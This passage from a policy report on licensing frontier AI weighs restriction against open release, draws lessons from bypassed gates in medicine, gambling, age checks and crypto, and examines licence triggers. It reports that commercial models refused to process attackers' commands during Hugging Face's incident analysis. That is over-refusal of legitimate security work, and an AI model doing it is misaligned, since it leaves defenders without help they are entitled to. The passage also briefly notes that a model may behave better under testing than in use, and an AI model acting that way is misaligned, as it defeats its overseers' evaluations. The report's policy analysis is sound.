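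Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find a substitute at a rate λ_S, and defenders find one at a rate λ_D. Commey assumes that these rates are constant, so a group that has already waited a year is no closer to success than when it started. The average wait is one divided by the rate. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation, a relay service or a foreign release, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

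The model also discounts the future, so access next year counts for more than access in ten years. With a discount rate ρ, a group can expect to have a substitute during a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. This fraction rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The paper's baseline sets ρ at 0.35 a year and gives the following results.

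| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of still having no substitute after one year | 39% | 50% |
| Share of the discounted future with access | 73% | 67% |

The advantage is an average. At these rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

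Without a release, half of defenders and 39% of adversaries would still lack a substitute for the model after one year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it immediately would therefore help defenders more.

Other figures reverse this result. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries (1.5 a year against 0.2), and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster, but the model is five times as useful to them, so they still gain slightly more from release.

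### People who would not look for a substitute

The comparison so far leaves out opportunistic misusers, who would misuse a model that is easy to get but wouldn't steal or distil one. They almost never find a substitute, so a gate keeps out nearly all of them, and release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. In the baseline, controlled access allows 4% as much misuse as minimally restricted weights. Publishing with safeguards allows 38% as much, even though the safeguards deter most of these users.

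Less skilled attackers are the best reason to keep a gate that skilled attackers can bypass. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* considers the argument that restriction still limits the typical attacker, because getting good results from other systems takes expertise. In the paper's tests, a setup that depended on months of expert design found nine of nine targets, while an autonomous one found none. How long this protection lasts depends on how soon, if ever, somebody packages the expert's work for others to use.

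### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before everyone else. For the window to succeed in Commey's model, they must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The second accounts for the window's length. In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. A 30-day window then succeeds 18% of the time, a six-month window 60%, and a one-year window 70%. Extending it forever would add only two more points. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, a one-year window succeeds 11%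 of the time and extending it doesn't help. For a regulator, helping defenders install fixes may be more useful than lengthening the window.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to such windows. It models a race in which defenders must find a flaw, then build, test and distribute a fix, while attackers need only find the flaw and write a working attack. Giving both sides a better AI model at once makes attacks more frequent and barely helps defenders. Giving it to defenders first does help them, and in one calibration the best window for Mythos Preview lasts about 168 days.

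That result assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, attackers would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. Landolt and colleagues also took their estimates of each side's abilities from a language model playing five security experts, so the window's exact length deserves little weight.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence. Mosk compared its members with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, before and after the launch. Members disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

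But a share can fall simply because the total grows, and Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. The study is therefore good evidence that early access led to more fixes and that disclosing the extra flaws did not set off more attacks, but weaker evidence that attacks declined. Anthropic also chose the members, and the data do not show whether users installed the fixes.

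Giving some organisations early access can change where those left out direct their effort. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This shift was probably useful, because it brought more scrutiny to software not yet examined with Mythos.

### When open release overtakes control

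Commey also works out how fast adversaries must find substitutes before publishing the weights becomes better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model, the answer comes from comparing two quantities:

- H is the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start.
- N is the net value of everything else that release would change. It includes defenders' gains and wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of never being able to recall the weights.

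Controlled access does not prevent all of H, because adversaries eventually find substitutes. It prevents only the share ρ/(λ_S + ρ), which is 27% at the baseline rates. Release is better if N is worth more than that. The threshold is therefore:

λ_S* = ρ × (H/N − 1)

If N is worth half of H, release is better than control once adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 0.35 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of just under three years. If N is worth a fifth of H, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, or an average wait of less than nine months. Control is always better if N is negative, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, and release is always better if N exceeds H.

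In the extreme case, a state already has an equally capable model, so restriction takes nothing away from it. The argument for restriction then has to rest on other misusers and on the danger of publishing a model that nobody can take back.

In the full model, where a wide gap between adversaries and defenders causes disproportionate harm, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first in the baseline. Publishing with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. The best window is close to the two-year maximum the model allows, and Commey says not to read its length as a recommendation.

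The ranking depends heavily on the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations chosen, not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases when Commey widened the input ranges and in 7.7% when the ranges were narrower.

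Fast substitution alone is not a strong argument for release. Controlled access came out ahead in 25.3% of cases when adversaries' substitution was in the slowest quarter of its range, and in 12.9% when it was in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference, with the share rising from 2.5% in its lowest quarter to 38.2% in its highest. An argument for release that shows only that λ_S exceeds λ_D therefore omits opportunistic misuse, which may matter more.

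Several assumptions limit how far the model applies to a real gate. The first is that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, which doesn't fit an AI model that finds flaws well but writes attacks badly. The second is that sophisticated adversaries can always remove safeguards from published weights. The third is that the two groups search independently, but a single open-weight release can reach both on the same day. A shared route makes the gate weaker but also fairer, since adding 1 to both baseline rates would narrow the adversaries' lead in access from about six percentage points to two.

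### What a regulator could observe

The baseline rates are illustrative, and Commey lists both groups' waiting times among six quantities that remain unmeasured. A regulator can still collect useful proxies, the easiest of which is the time until another developer publishes a comparable model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one such figure in its title.

A publication date shows when a substitute becomes available, but some users will need much longer before they can use it. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A criminal group could rent those more easily than a small hospital could buy them. Authorities should therefore estimate the wait separately for each group, and for a named task such as writing a working attack.

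Deployment is easier to measure. An authority could require members of an early-access programme to report how long they take to produce a tested fix, which systems they have covered and how many users have installed it. Providers could report how often they catch people evading account restrictions, and how often they refuse legitimate security work. Such refusals can matter in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, and its team finished the analysis using a copy of GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

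The hardest quantities to measure are either secret, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has stolen the weights, or hypothetical, such as how many people would misuse a model if it were free to download. An authority should publish a range for each of these and check whether its decision changes within that range. Commey also proposes that each release decision name the events that would reopen it, including new foreign weights, a sharp fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and defenders' failure to deploy the fixes they promised.

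## What bypassed gates in other fields have achieved

Records from older gates can supply some of these numbers. The regulation of medicines shows what else must be in place for a licensing law to work. Gambling sites, pornography sites, chatbots and cryptocurrency exchanges resemble AI services in that a customer can often reach an unlicensed one from home in minutes.

### Medicines and the conditions behind approval

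The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system depends on conditions that developed alongside the law over most of a century. In 1906 Congress let federal officials inspect and remove drugs, but only once they were on sale. It added a requirement for review before sale in the 1930s and for proof of effectiveness in 1962.

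| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A defined molecule, which the maker registers before human trials | Further training or new software around a model can change its risks, so it is unclear when a new product begins |
| Identifiable firms | High costs and patent claims bring developers into the open | The main developers are well known, but many other firms modify and deploy their models |
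| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, that large trials can count | Severe harms may have no precedent, and no indicators of them are well established |
| Observable testing | Trials involve registration, clinics and outside scientists | Developers test in private and keep incomplete records |
| Observable development | Insurers and drug-enforcement agencies notice unapproved products | Cloud companies may notice a very large training run, but not a small or foreign one |
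| A supportive industry | A manageable number of firms, and doctors who control use | Few leading firms so far, and no equivalent of the prescribing doctor |

Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious gaps are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions on developers and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe. A drug trial can estimate how often a medicine damages the liver because thousands of patients take it and doctors know what to look for. Testers of an AI model mostly look for failures that somebody has already imagined. Banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in use.

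A failed product is also more dangerous in AI than in medicine. A model may fail its tests because it is good at something dangerous, which could make it worth stealing, while few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials.

Insurers do much of the enforcement in medicine. A patient who wants insurance to pay must generally use a recognised provider and a drug on the insurer's list. Most patients therefore have a financial reason to stay with approved drugs, even without inspectors watching them. Frontier AI has no equivalent payer. Large companies could refuse to buy unlicensed models, or their insurers could require them to refuse, but this would not affect a person who downloads a model for free.

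Even in medicine, the regulator has less power over a firm after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI authority that granted a licence in return for promised tests could expect developers to leave many of them unfinished unless it could suspend the licence.

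The record on relocation is more encouraging. Europe long had weaker standards for drug trials than the United States, but this didn't start a race to the bottom. European rules became stricter, and many observers now consider them the tougher of the two. However, drug makers need to sell in both markets, unlike a developer that gives away its weights.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but that governments could build them, partly by learning from lighter rules. *Certified Safe* favors approval regulation more strongly, but it also calls for several of the supporting measures to be under way before a regulator applies it to frontier models. The two papers differ more on how firmly to commit to approval before the conditions are in place than on which conditions are missing.

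### A side route and a grey market

Most medical devices that need FDA review lawfully avoid the full approval process. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. This saves time and money when the change is small. But the new device can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so a series of small changes can lead to a device that is no longer substantially equivalent to the first.

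A metal hip implant from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, reached American patients through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, which clears devices that are similar to one already on the market, usually without new clinical trials. DePuy recalled its ASR implants worldwide in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing 510(k), but it remains in use. The FDA had authorised more than 800 devices that use AI by May 2024, most of them through 510(k), according to *Certified Safe*. An AI law that waived tests for models resembling an approved one would need to compare each new model with the one that officials tested, not just with its immediate predecessor.

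Carpenter and Ezell also point to activity at the edges of the drug market, such as nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis. A more recent example is semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Websites sell unapproved vials of it labeled "for research use only", and customers inject it at home. The FDA sent warning letters to several sellers in December 2024. The label imitates a real exemption for laboratory chemicals. Developers could misuse exemptions for AI research in the same way, so an authority would have to look at who uses a model and for what, regardless of how its developer labels it.

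Neither example shows that drug approval has failed. Making a new medicine in secret is hard, and most people get their drugs through a doctor and a pharmacy. Gates on online services are much easier to bypass.

### Online gambling in Sweden

Sweden opened its online betting and casino market to licensed private companies in 2019. Officials judge the result by the channelisation rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed operators. The rate is usually based on turnover, meaning what gamblers stake minus what they win back. At a rate of 85%, unlicensed operators keep 15 of every 100 kronor that gamblers lose.

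The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) puts the channelling rate at 85% for 2024, compared with an estimate of well under 50% before the 2019 reform. The authority's next report, published in Swedish (Spelinspektionen, 2026), gives 84% for 2025. The state's target is at least 90%, according to the gambling news site SoloAzar.

This is the largest change in any of the five cases, but much of it probably came from companies taking out licences rather than gamblers switching sites. When a foreign site with Swedish customers took out a licence, all their play on it became licensed play. That is still a success for a government that wants oversight, because licensed companies must follow Swedish rules, including those of Spelpaus, a national register through which people can bar themselves from every licensed site.

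Spelpaus also gives people a reason to leave the licensed market. In the 2025 survey, the main reasons people gave for gambling outside it were that they were or had been barred through Spelpaus, that they believed their chances of winning were better elsewhere, and that they wanted games the Swedish market doesn't offer. The people who bypass the system therefore include those the register was meant to protect. Something similar is likely with AI, since a customer who fails an identity check has more reason than anyone else to look for another model.

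The share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites also varies by product. SoloAzar reports estimates of 92–96% for betting and 72–82% for online casino games. An average for all AI use could hide a similar difference if nearly everyone writing emails used a licensed model but a much smaller share of hackers did.

### How to count play that nobody reports

Unlicensed operators don't report their Swedish turnover, so every channelisation rate is an estimate. SBC News' *Sweden's channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026) reports that the official 84% is the average of 89% from a survey of players and 78% from estimates based on internet traffic.

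Both methods have weaknesses. For the 2024 figure, the authority's contractor surveyed 5,767 adults and asked how much they had staked the last time they gambled, and where. Many gamblers don't know whether a site has a licence, so the authority corrected answers that clearly conflicted with the name of the site. The sample also included few users of unlicensed sites, and the question about why they used them drew only 71 responses. Traffic figures don't depend on gamblers' memories, but they come from commercial models that the authority cannot fully inspect, and they can miss sites.

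Industry groups have produced lower rates of licensed play. A 2023 survey for BOS, a trade association for online gambling, counted every "I don't know" answer as use of an unlicensed site. Leaving those answers out raises many of the survey's results by about ten percentage points. The authority found that people who were unsure had typically played on licensed sites, which suggests that leaving them out is more accurate.

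The betting company ATG estimates the channelisation rate, the share of gambling money that goes to licensed sites, by counting visits and assuming that each visit to an unlicensed site brings in 10 to 20 times as much money as a visit to a licensed one. The Swedish Gambling Authority sees no support for this assumption. If 95 of every 100 visits go to licensed sites, the rate is 95% when all visits are worth the same, 66% when an unlicensed visit is worth ten times as much, and 49% when it is worth twenty times as much. ATG's own estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was between 72% and 84%, according to Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden*.

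The research company H2 Gambling Capital cut its estimate of the licensed share of Sweden's gambling market from 91% to 72%, and the Swedish gambling authority has stopped using its data. Licensed companies in the competitive part of the market had a turnover of 18.1 billion kronor in 2024. Unlicensed operators would have taken another 3.2 billion if the licensed share was 85%, or 7 billion if it was 72%. The size of the unlicensed market is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, even though the regulator has worked on the problem for years, and an AI authority should be at least as unsure of its first estimates.

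### When the licensed product gets worse

In the Netherlands, the answer depends even more on whether one counts players or money. About 94% of players use licensed operators, according to SBC News (2026). But licensed operators' share of the money fell from 56% at the start of 2025 to 53% in the second half, according to Dutch regulator figures reported by SBC News.

If nobody used both kinds of site, these figures would mean that a customer of an unlicensed operator loses about 14 times as much as a customer of a licensed one. Some people use both, so the true ratio is different, but a small group clearly accounts for a large part of the money lost. As with shares of developers, the share of AI users who stay with licensed models would be a poor measure of the share of risk.

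The trend in the Dutch rate is less clear than its level. Another SBC News report gives 49% for early 2025, while the first gives 56%. In April 2026, the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), described the rate as similar to that of early 2025. The regulator derives the money figure partly from Google search volumes, so a change of three points may not mean much.

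Licensed gambling has become less attractive to heavy players. Operators must enforce net deposit limits of €700 a month, or €300 for players aged 18 to 24. The gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, and the government expected the increases to raise an extra €216 million a year from 2026, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). The regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, has acknowledged that its protective measures may have helped the illegal market, though he also pointed to cryptocurrency gambling and to similar growth elsewhere in Europe.

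Some players may be getting round the limits without leaving the licensed market. The number of accounts with legal operators has grown to 1.38 million while the number of players has not, which could mean that people are spreading their deposits over several companies. Any limit that each provider applies separately has this weakness, and an AI user could exploit it by splitting a dangerous project among several licensed models.

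The Dutch authorities face a trade-off because a deposit limit can protect the people who stay on licensed gambling sites but push out some of those who most need protection. Long waits and frequent refusals could likewise drive users away from a licensed AI model, especially if they also annoy people with legitimate work to do.

### Age checks in American states

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that each visitor is at least 18, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. The gate in these laws applies to users, and sites need no permit to open.

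Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors in nearly every state with an age-verification law. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest, belong to a Czech company and kept operating in those states without checking ages. Visitors could also get past Pornhub's block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another place.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) followed about 550,000 American computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company record their browsing. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to 8 weeks after. The tracking software recorded visits even when someone used a VPN, so the researchers could distinguish people who had stopped visiting Pornhub from people who had only disguised their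 location.

For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

- 50 hours were on sites that ignored the law and continued as before.
- 30 hours stayed on the restricted sites, mostly through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law.
- 10 hours ended.

In terms of the earlier estimate, the law effectively reached about half of the activity, and 80% of that was displaced, leaving a 10% reduction. Closing one route would not have been enough. Brown and colleagues discuss checks built into phones and computers, which would work even with a VPN, but people could still have moved to a site that ignored the law.

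The reduction appeared quickly and lasted through the two months that the researchers studied, but no group they examined cut its time on adult sites by more than about 15%. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that every panel member was an adult, while the laws are meant for children. Desktop computers in homes with children showed a larger fall than those in homes without, which may mean the laws affect minors more, but the behaviour of young adults suggests the opposite. The data also exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The 10% figure is therefore better treated as an indication of how large the leaks can be than as a constant that applies elsewhere.

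Studies of Google searches found the same responses but could not measure their size. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* compared states that had passed laws with a statistical stand-in built from other states. After three months, searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws had fallen 51%, and searches for a leading site that did not had risen 48.1%. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that searches for "VPN" rose 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

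Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, but time spent on all adult sites fell by only 8%, so a regulator that looked only at Pornhub would have overestimated the overall drop. An AI authority could make the same mistake if it judged licensing by how many people a licensed provider turned away.

### The British rules of 2025

Britain has a stronger law. Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required sites with pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have a site blocked. Pornhub introduced checks at first, but from 2 February 2026 in Britain it admitted only users who had already verified their age.

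Daily use of VPN apps more than doubled, from about 650,000 people before the rules to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August, according to Ofcom. By November it had dropped to around 900,000. Some of the early users were probably curious or worried about privacy, and Ofcom's count does not separate them from people who wanted to avoid an age check.

Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. Ofcom estimated that visits to pornography sites overall had fallen by almost a third. Both figures may exaggerate the effect, because British visitors who use a VPN can appear to be foreign. Still, a fall of a third is several times what Brown and colleagues measured in America. If even half of that fall is real, the threat of fines and blocking, which can reach foreign companies, probably made a difference. The comparison is tentative because no one has yet published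 a British study with data as detailed as the American panel's.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In the closest case to AI licensing, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the block suspended a product already in use, it is better evidence of how users react to losing a model than of how a developer reacts to a review.

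Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the first days of Italy's block on ChatGPT by comparing more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. Other measures of their output showed no clear change.

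Their revised study reversed the main result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. The block had no significant overall effect on how much code people produced, although Italians closed fewer reported problems in their software. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output during the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been wasting beginners' time.

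*Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity among Italian users. The three results differ in size and direction, so they are poor evidence of how much the block harmed Italy. The block also did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so a study of programmers measures the effect of losing one tool while a close substitute remained available.

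The evidence on bypass is more consistent. In the 2023 study, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day, on a scale where 100 is the highest level of interest in the period. The rise averaged about 21 points over the whole working week. The number of Italians using bridges to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Bridges are entry points that are harder for websites and censors to spot. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which ended when the block did.

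Searches show that people looked for a way around the block, but not how many found one. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so a programmer might have regained access at home but not at work. A gate may therefore restrict companies more than individuals, including those companies' own employees when they are at home. That helps a regulator worried about commercial use but does little to stop a criminal acting alone.

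The authority also got OpenAI to give European users a way to object to the use of their data for training and to add an age check for new users in Italy, changes that no VPN could undo. Users' evasion hardly weakened the pressure on OpenAI, because the company wanted to operate openly in Italy and the rest of the European Union. A short block that many users evade can therefore still change how a developer behaves.

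### New York's licence for cryptocurrency firms

New York introduced the BitLicense in June 2015. Any company that stored, exchanged or issued virtual currency for New York residents had to apply to the state's Department of Financial Services by 8 August or stop serving them. Applicants paid $5,000 and had to meet requirements on capital, security, record-keeping and customer checks. Several companies said complying would cost far more than the fee.

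Kraken, Bitfinex, ShapeShift, GoCoin and BitQuick were among the companies that withdrew from New York. Those that stayed often waited a long time. By January 2017 the state's financial regulator had issued only three BitLicenses, to Circle, Coinbase and a Ripple subsidiary, although it had also admitted a few firms under an older trust company charter. In 2020 it created a conditional licence that let a newcomer start by working with an approved firm.

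Some New Yorkers kept trading on exchanges that had withdrawn from the state. In 2018 the state's attorney general asked 13 exchanges about their practices. Kraken, Binance, Gate.io and Huobi replied that they did not allow trading from New York. The attorney general's office investigated and referred Kraken, Binance and Gate.io to the financial regulator for possibly operating there unlawfully. In 2021 Bitfinex and the related company Tether paid $18.5 million in a settlement that required them to stop trading with New Yorkers. An AI developer's statement that it does not serve a country is therefore weak evidence unless someone tests it.

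The later collapse of several cryptocurrency firms is some evidence that the licence protected New Yorkers. FTX, which failed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, had no BitLicense, and its American exchange did not accept New York residents. But the protection was incomplete. That month, customers of a lending programme at Gemini, which held a New York trust charter, lost access to their money when Gemini's partner Genesis, whose cryptocurrency trading company held a BitLicense, stopped withdrawals.

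These individual cases don't show how much money the licence saved or how much trading it moved. The firms' departures were easy to count and got a lot of attention, but the losses New Yorkers avoided and the useful products they went without are much harder to see. Reports of AI companies leaving a country would have the same bias.

### When a leaky gate still changed behaviour

The gates had the most effect on companies with business to lose in the country. Gambling operators took Swedish licences to keep advertising and selling there openly, and OpenAI changed its service to return to Italy. Pornhub restricted access in American states with age-verification laws, while less prominent foreign rivals such as XVideos ignored those laws. A frontier developer with large customers and offices in the country is in a similar position to OpenAI in 2023, while one that publishes weights from abroad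 and earns little there is closer to XVideos.

Users changed their behaviour most when the lawful option was good enough that few of them wanted another. Licensed betting in Sweden keeps nearly all its customers, while licensed online casinos lose far more of theirs to unlicensed sites. Approved drugs have a further advantage because insurance makes them cheaper for patients than unapproved ones. AI licensing could copy this by giving licensed models access to government contracts, sensitive data or faster review of later versions. Without such benefits, users would see only delays and refusals from licensing.

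A gate achieves less when people can easily find a substitute for what it restricts. Someone who cannot open one pornography site can open a similar one for free, and 80% of the restricted activity continued. Medicines are harder to replace because few people can make them at home. AI currently falls between these two cases. A free model may handle ordinary tasks nearly as well as a restricted one, but the best restricted models have been some months ahead at writing working cyberattacks.

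How much leakage a government can accept also depends on the harm. Gambling losses add up across many people, so supervising 85% of the money does a lot of good even if the rest escapes. A catastrophe might need only one capable group with one unlicensed model, so a high channelisation rate would offer little reassurance. The Dutch figures also show how much can remain outside a system that 94% of people use.

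## Choosing which models need a licence

A licensing law's trigger determines which models need a licence, so it sets the coverage figure in the earlier estimate. Even an excellent review cannot stop a model that the trigger misses. If the trigger catches models responsible for 30% of the risk instead of 80%, and the invented figures for compliance, review and displacement stay the same, licensing prevents 13% of the risk instead of 35%.

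Legislators can require a licence based on a model's training compute, its performance in tests, the size of its developer, or an official's decision to name that particular model. A developer can lawfully avoid meeting each of these criteria.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the answer | A lawful way to stay outside | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Get the same ability from less training | Measures what went into a model, not what it can do |
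| Tested capability | During or after training | Test the model without the tools that bring out its best work | Comes too late to prevent theft during training |
| Developer size | When the accounts are ready | Have a smaller, independent company train the model | Misses capable small developers |
| Designation by an official | When the official acts | Release the model before officials know enough to act | Hard to predict and open to political misuse |

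An official can check a developer's figure for training compute against a cloud company's records. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls a compute threshold a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention. The threshold relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its training compute, data and parameters. But two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. The bill applied only to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, so cheaper chips alone could have taken a model outside it.

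A capability test is more closely tied to the harm that worries the authority. A developer can stay below the test's threshold by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which is a success for the rule if the model then lacks the dangerous ability. But a developer could also test half-heartedly, giving the model one attempt at each task with no software tools and little time to reason, and truthfully report a low score. The law would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities.

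Size tests exempt universities and start-ups, but a large company could avoid them by paying an independent start-up to train a model and then buying exclusive use of it. Counting a company's affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does, would not cover a start-up linked to the company only by a contract.

Designation is the hardest trigger to design around because it sets no threshold for a developer to stay just below. The EU AI Act has a compute test but also allows the European Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. However, officials can designate only the models they know about, so developers must also be required to report new ones. Designation also makes planning difficult because developers cannot tell in advance whether they will need a licence.

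### Out of scope, exempt or in a lighter category

Yew and colleagues sort the lawful ways to avoid duties under the AI Act into three types. A company can put itself outside the law's scope, use an exemption from some or all duties, or move into a category with lighter duties. They give historical examples of each.

When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers switched to radiation and mutation-causing chemicals, which produced plants with similar qualities that the law did not class as genetically modified. An AI company could similarly add a person who nominally approves each output, then argue that its product is no longer "machine-based" or autonomous enough to count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. This might hardly change the risk, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. A licence for frontier models would be harder to avoid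 this way because it applies to the model itself. However, depending on how the law defines a single model, a developer may be able to avoid the licence by combining several smaller models, each below the threshold, into one service.

The best-known exemption in their examples is from the international whaling rules, which allowed hunting for scientific research. Japan used it to kill about 330 whales a year. The AI Act also exempts research, and a laboratory could call a commercially valuable model a research project for as long as the law let it. Courts sometimes reject such claims. In American patent cases, several defendants who were trying to make money from someone else's invention claimed an exemption for experiments and lost.

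Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 so that US environmental rules classed it as a light truck, which faced looser requirements than a passenger car. A developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10^25 FLOP, which would normally spare it the AI Act's stricter duties.

These gaps need different fixes. A definition based on what a product can do is harder to avoid by switching techniques than one based on how a company made it. A research exemption can end once the developer earns money from the model or lets outsiders use it. If duties increase in small steps, a developer gains little by staying just below a threshold.

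### Four ways to need less training compute

Compute thresholds can also miss developers who aren't trying to avoid them. Every developer wants to train good models more cheaply, and one that succeeds may fall below a threshold as a result. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that have this effect, and how the AI Act and the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have treated them.

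The first is fine-tuning, further training of a finished base model, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. It usually takes much less compute than pretraining, the original training run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as pretraining. They recommend counting it towards a threshold when it exceeds 15%.

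Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains it further with 3 × 10^25. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 covers this model if it counts the total, 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counts only the first run. The 15% rule also covers it, since the extra training is 37.5% of the original. SB 1047 had a clause for fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would not have applied here because it covered only base models that were already above the main threshold.

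The 15% allowance also leaves a gap. A developer could pretrain a model with just under 10^26 FLOP, then fine-tune it with 14% more, reaching a total of nearly 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP without needing a licence. If the law measured each round of fine-tuning separately, the developer could keep adding compute this way. The AI Act avoids the problem by referring to the "cumulative" compute used for training.

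Fine-tuning also matters more now than the 2% figure suggests. The models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, such as Google's Flan and Minerva, predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that OpenAI made o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A threshold that counted only pretraining compute could therefore have exempted the newer, better model while covering the older one.

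The second technique is to train a new model with help from an existing one. In distillation, the new model learns from the old one's outputs, which developers sometimes obtain from a rival through false accounts. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, let a model trained by reinforcement learning start from what an earlier one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators plan for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and an existing model's help might match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26.

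A regulator could multiply the compute of every model that reuses another by ten before applying a 10^26 threshold. That multiplier would be too high for many developers, because ten is the top of the range and they will save much less. The rule would in effect lower the threshold to 10^25 for anyone who reuses a model, and since reuse is common, it might be simpler to lower the threshold for everyone.

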